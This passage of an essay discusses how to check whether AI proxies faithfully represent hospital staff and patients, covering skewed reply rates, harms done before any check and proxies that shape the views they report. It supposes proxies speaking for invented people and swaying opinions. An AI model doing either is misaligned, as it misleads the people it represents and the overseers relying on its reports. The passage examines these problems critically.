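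The test covers only people who hear about their proxies and reply. If 60 of the 200 staff reply and 48 endorse their proxies, management can report 80 percent approval, although only 24 percent of all staff gave it. Those who don't reply may be busy, or they may be the least inclined to trust an email from management. Patients who were unconscious when a proxy spoke for them may never be able to reply, and if the proxy spoke for an invented nurse, there is nobody to ask.

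Some harms also happen before anyone asks. If a doctor comes late on the first night of the new rule because a nurse no longer has a number to quote, Tom's refusal a week later can stop the rule but can't help that patient. The more lasting the harm, the less a later check can replace asking people beforehand.

The hardest cases are those in which the proxy has changed the view it is supposed to match. Hall and colleagues remark that the reversed opinions might have become lasting beliefs if they had not told people about the trick. Chwang faces a similar problem with brainwashing. He would give more weight to the opinion a person held beforehand, but admits that this doesn't help when there was none, as with children who grow up inside a cult. He thinks the answer depends on whether the person reached the view through their own reasoning, and leaves open how to tell.

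Tom may have had no opinion about the triage rule before the email arrived, so the proxy's explanation may have been the first account of his view he had read. Asking for his own answer before sending the email would keep the email from influencing it in a single test, but a year of talking things over with a proxy could already have shaped that answer. The hospital could at least measure the email's influence by having the model write the best case for yes and the best case for no from each person's record, then sending each member of staff one of the two at random. If most of them reply that the email gave their view, whichever version they received, their replies are poor evidence of what they thought beforehand, and the hospital still has to ask Tom what he thinks of the rule.
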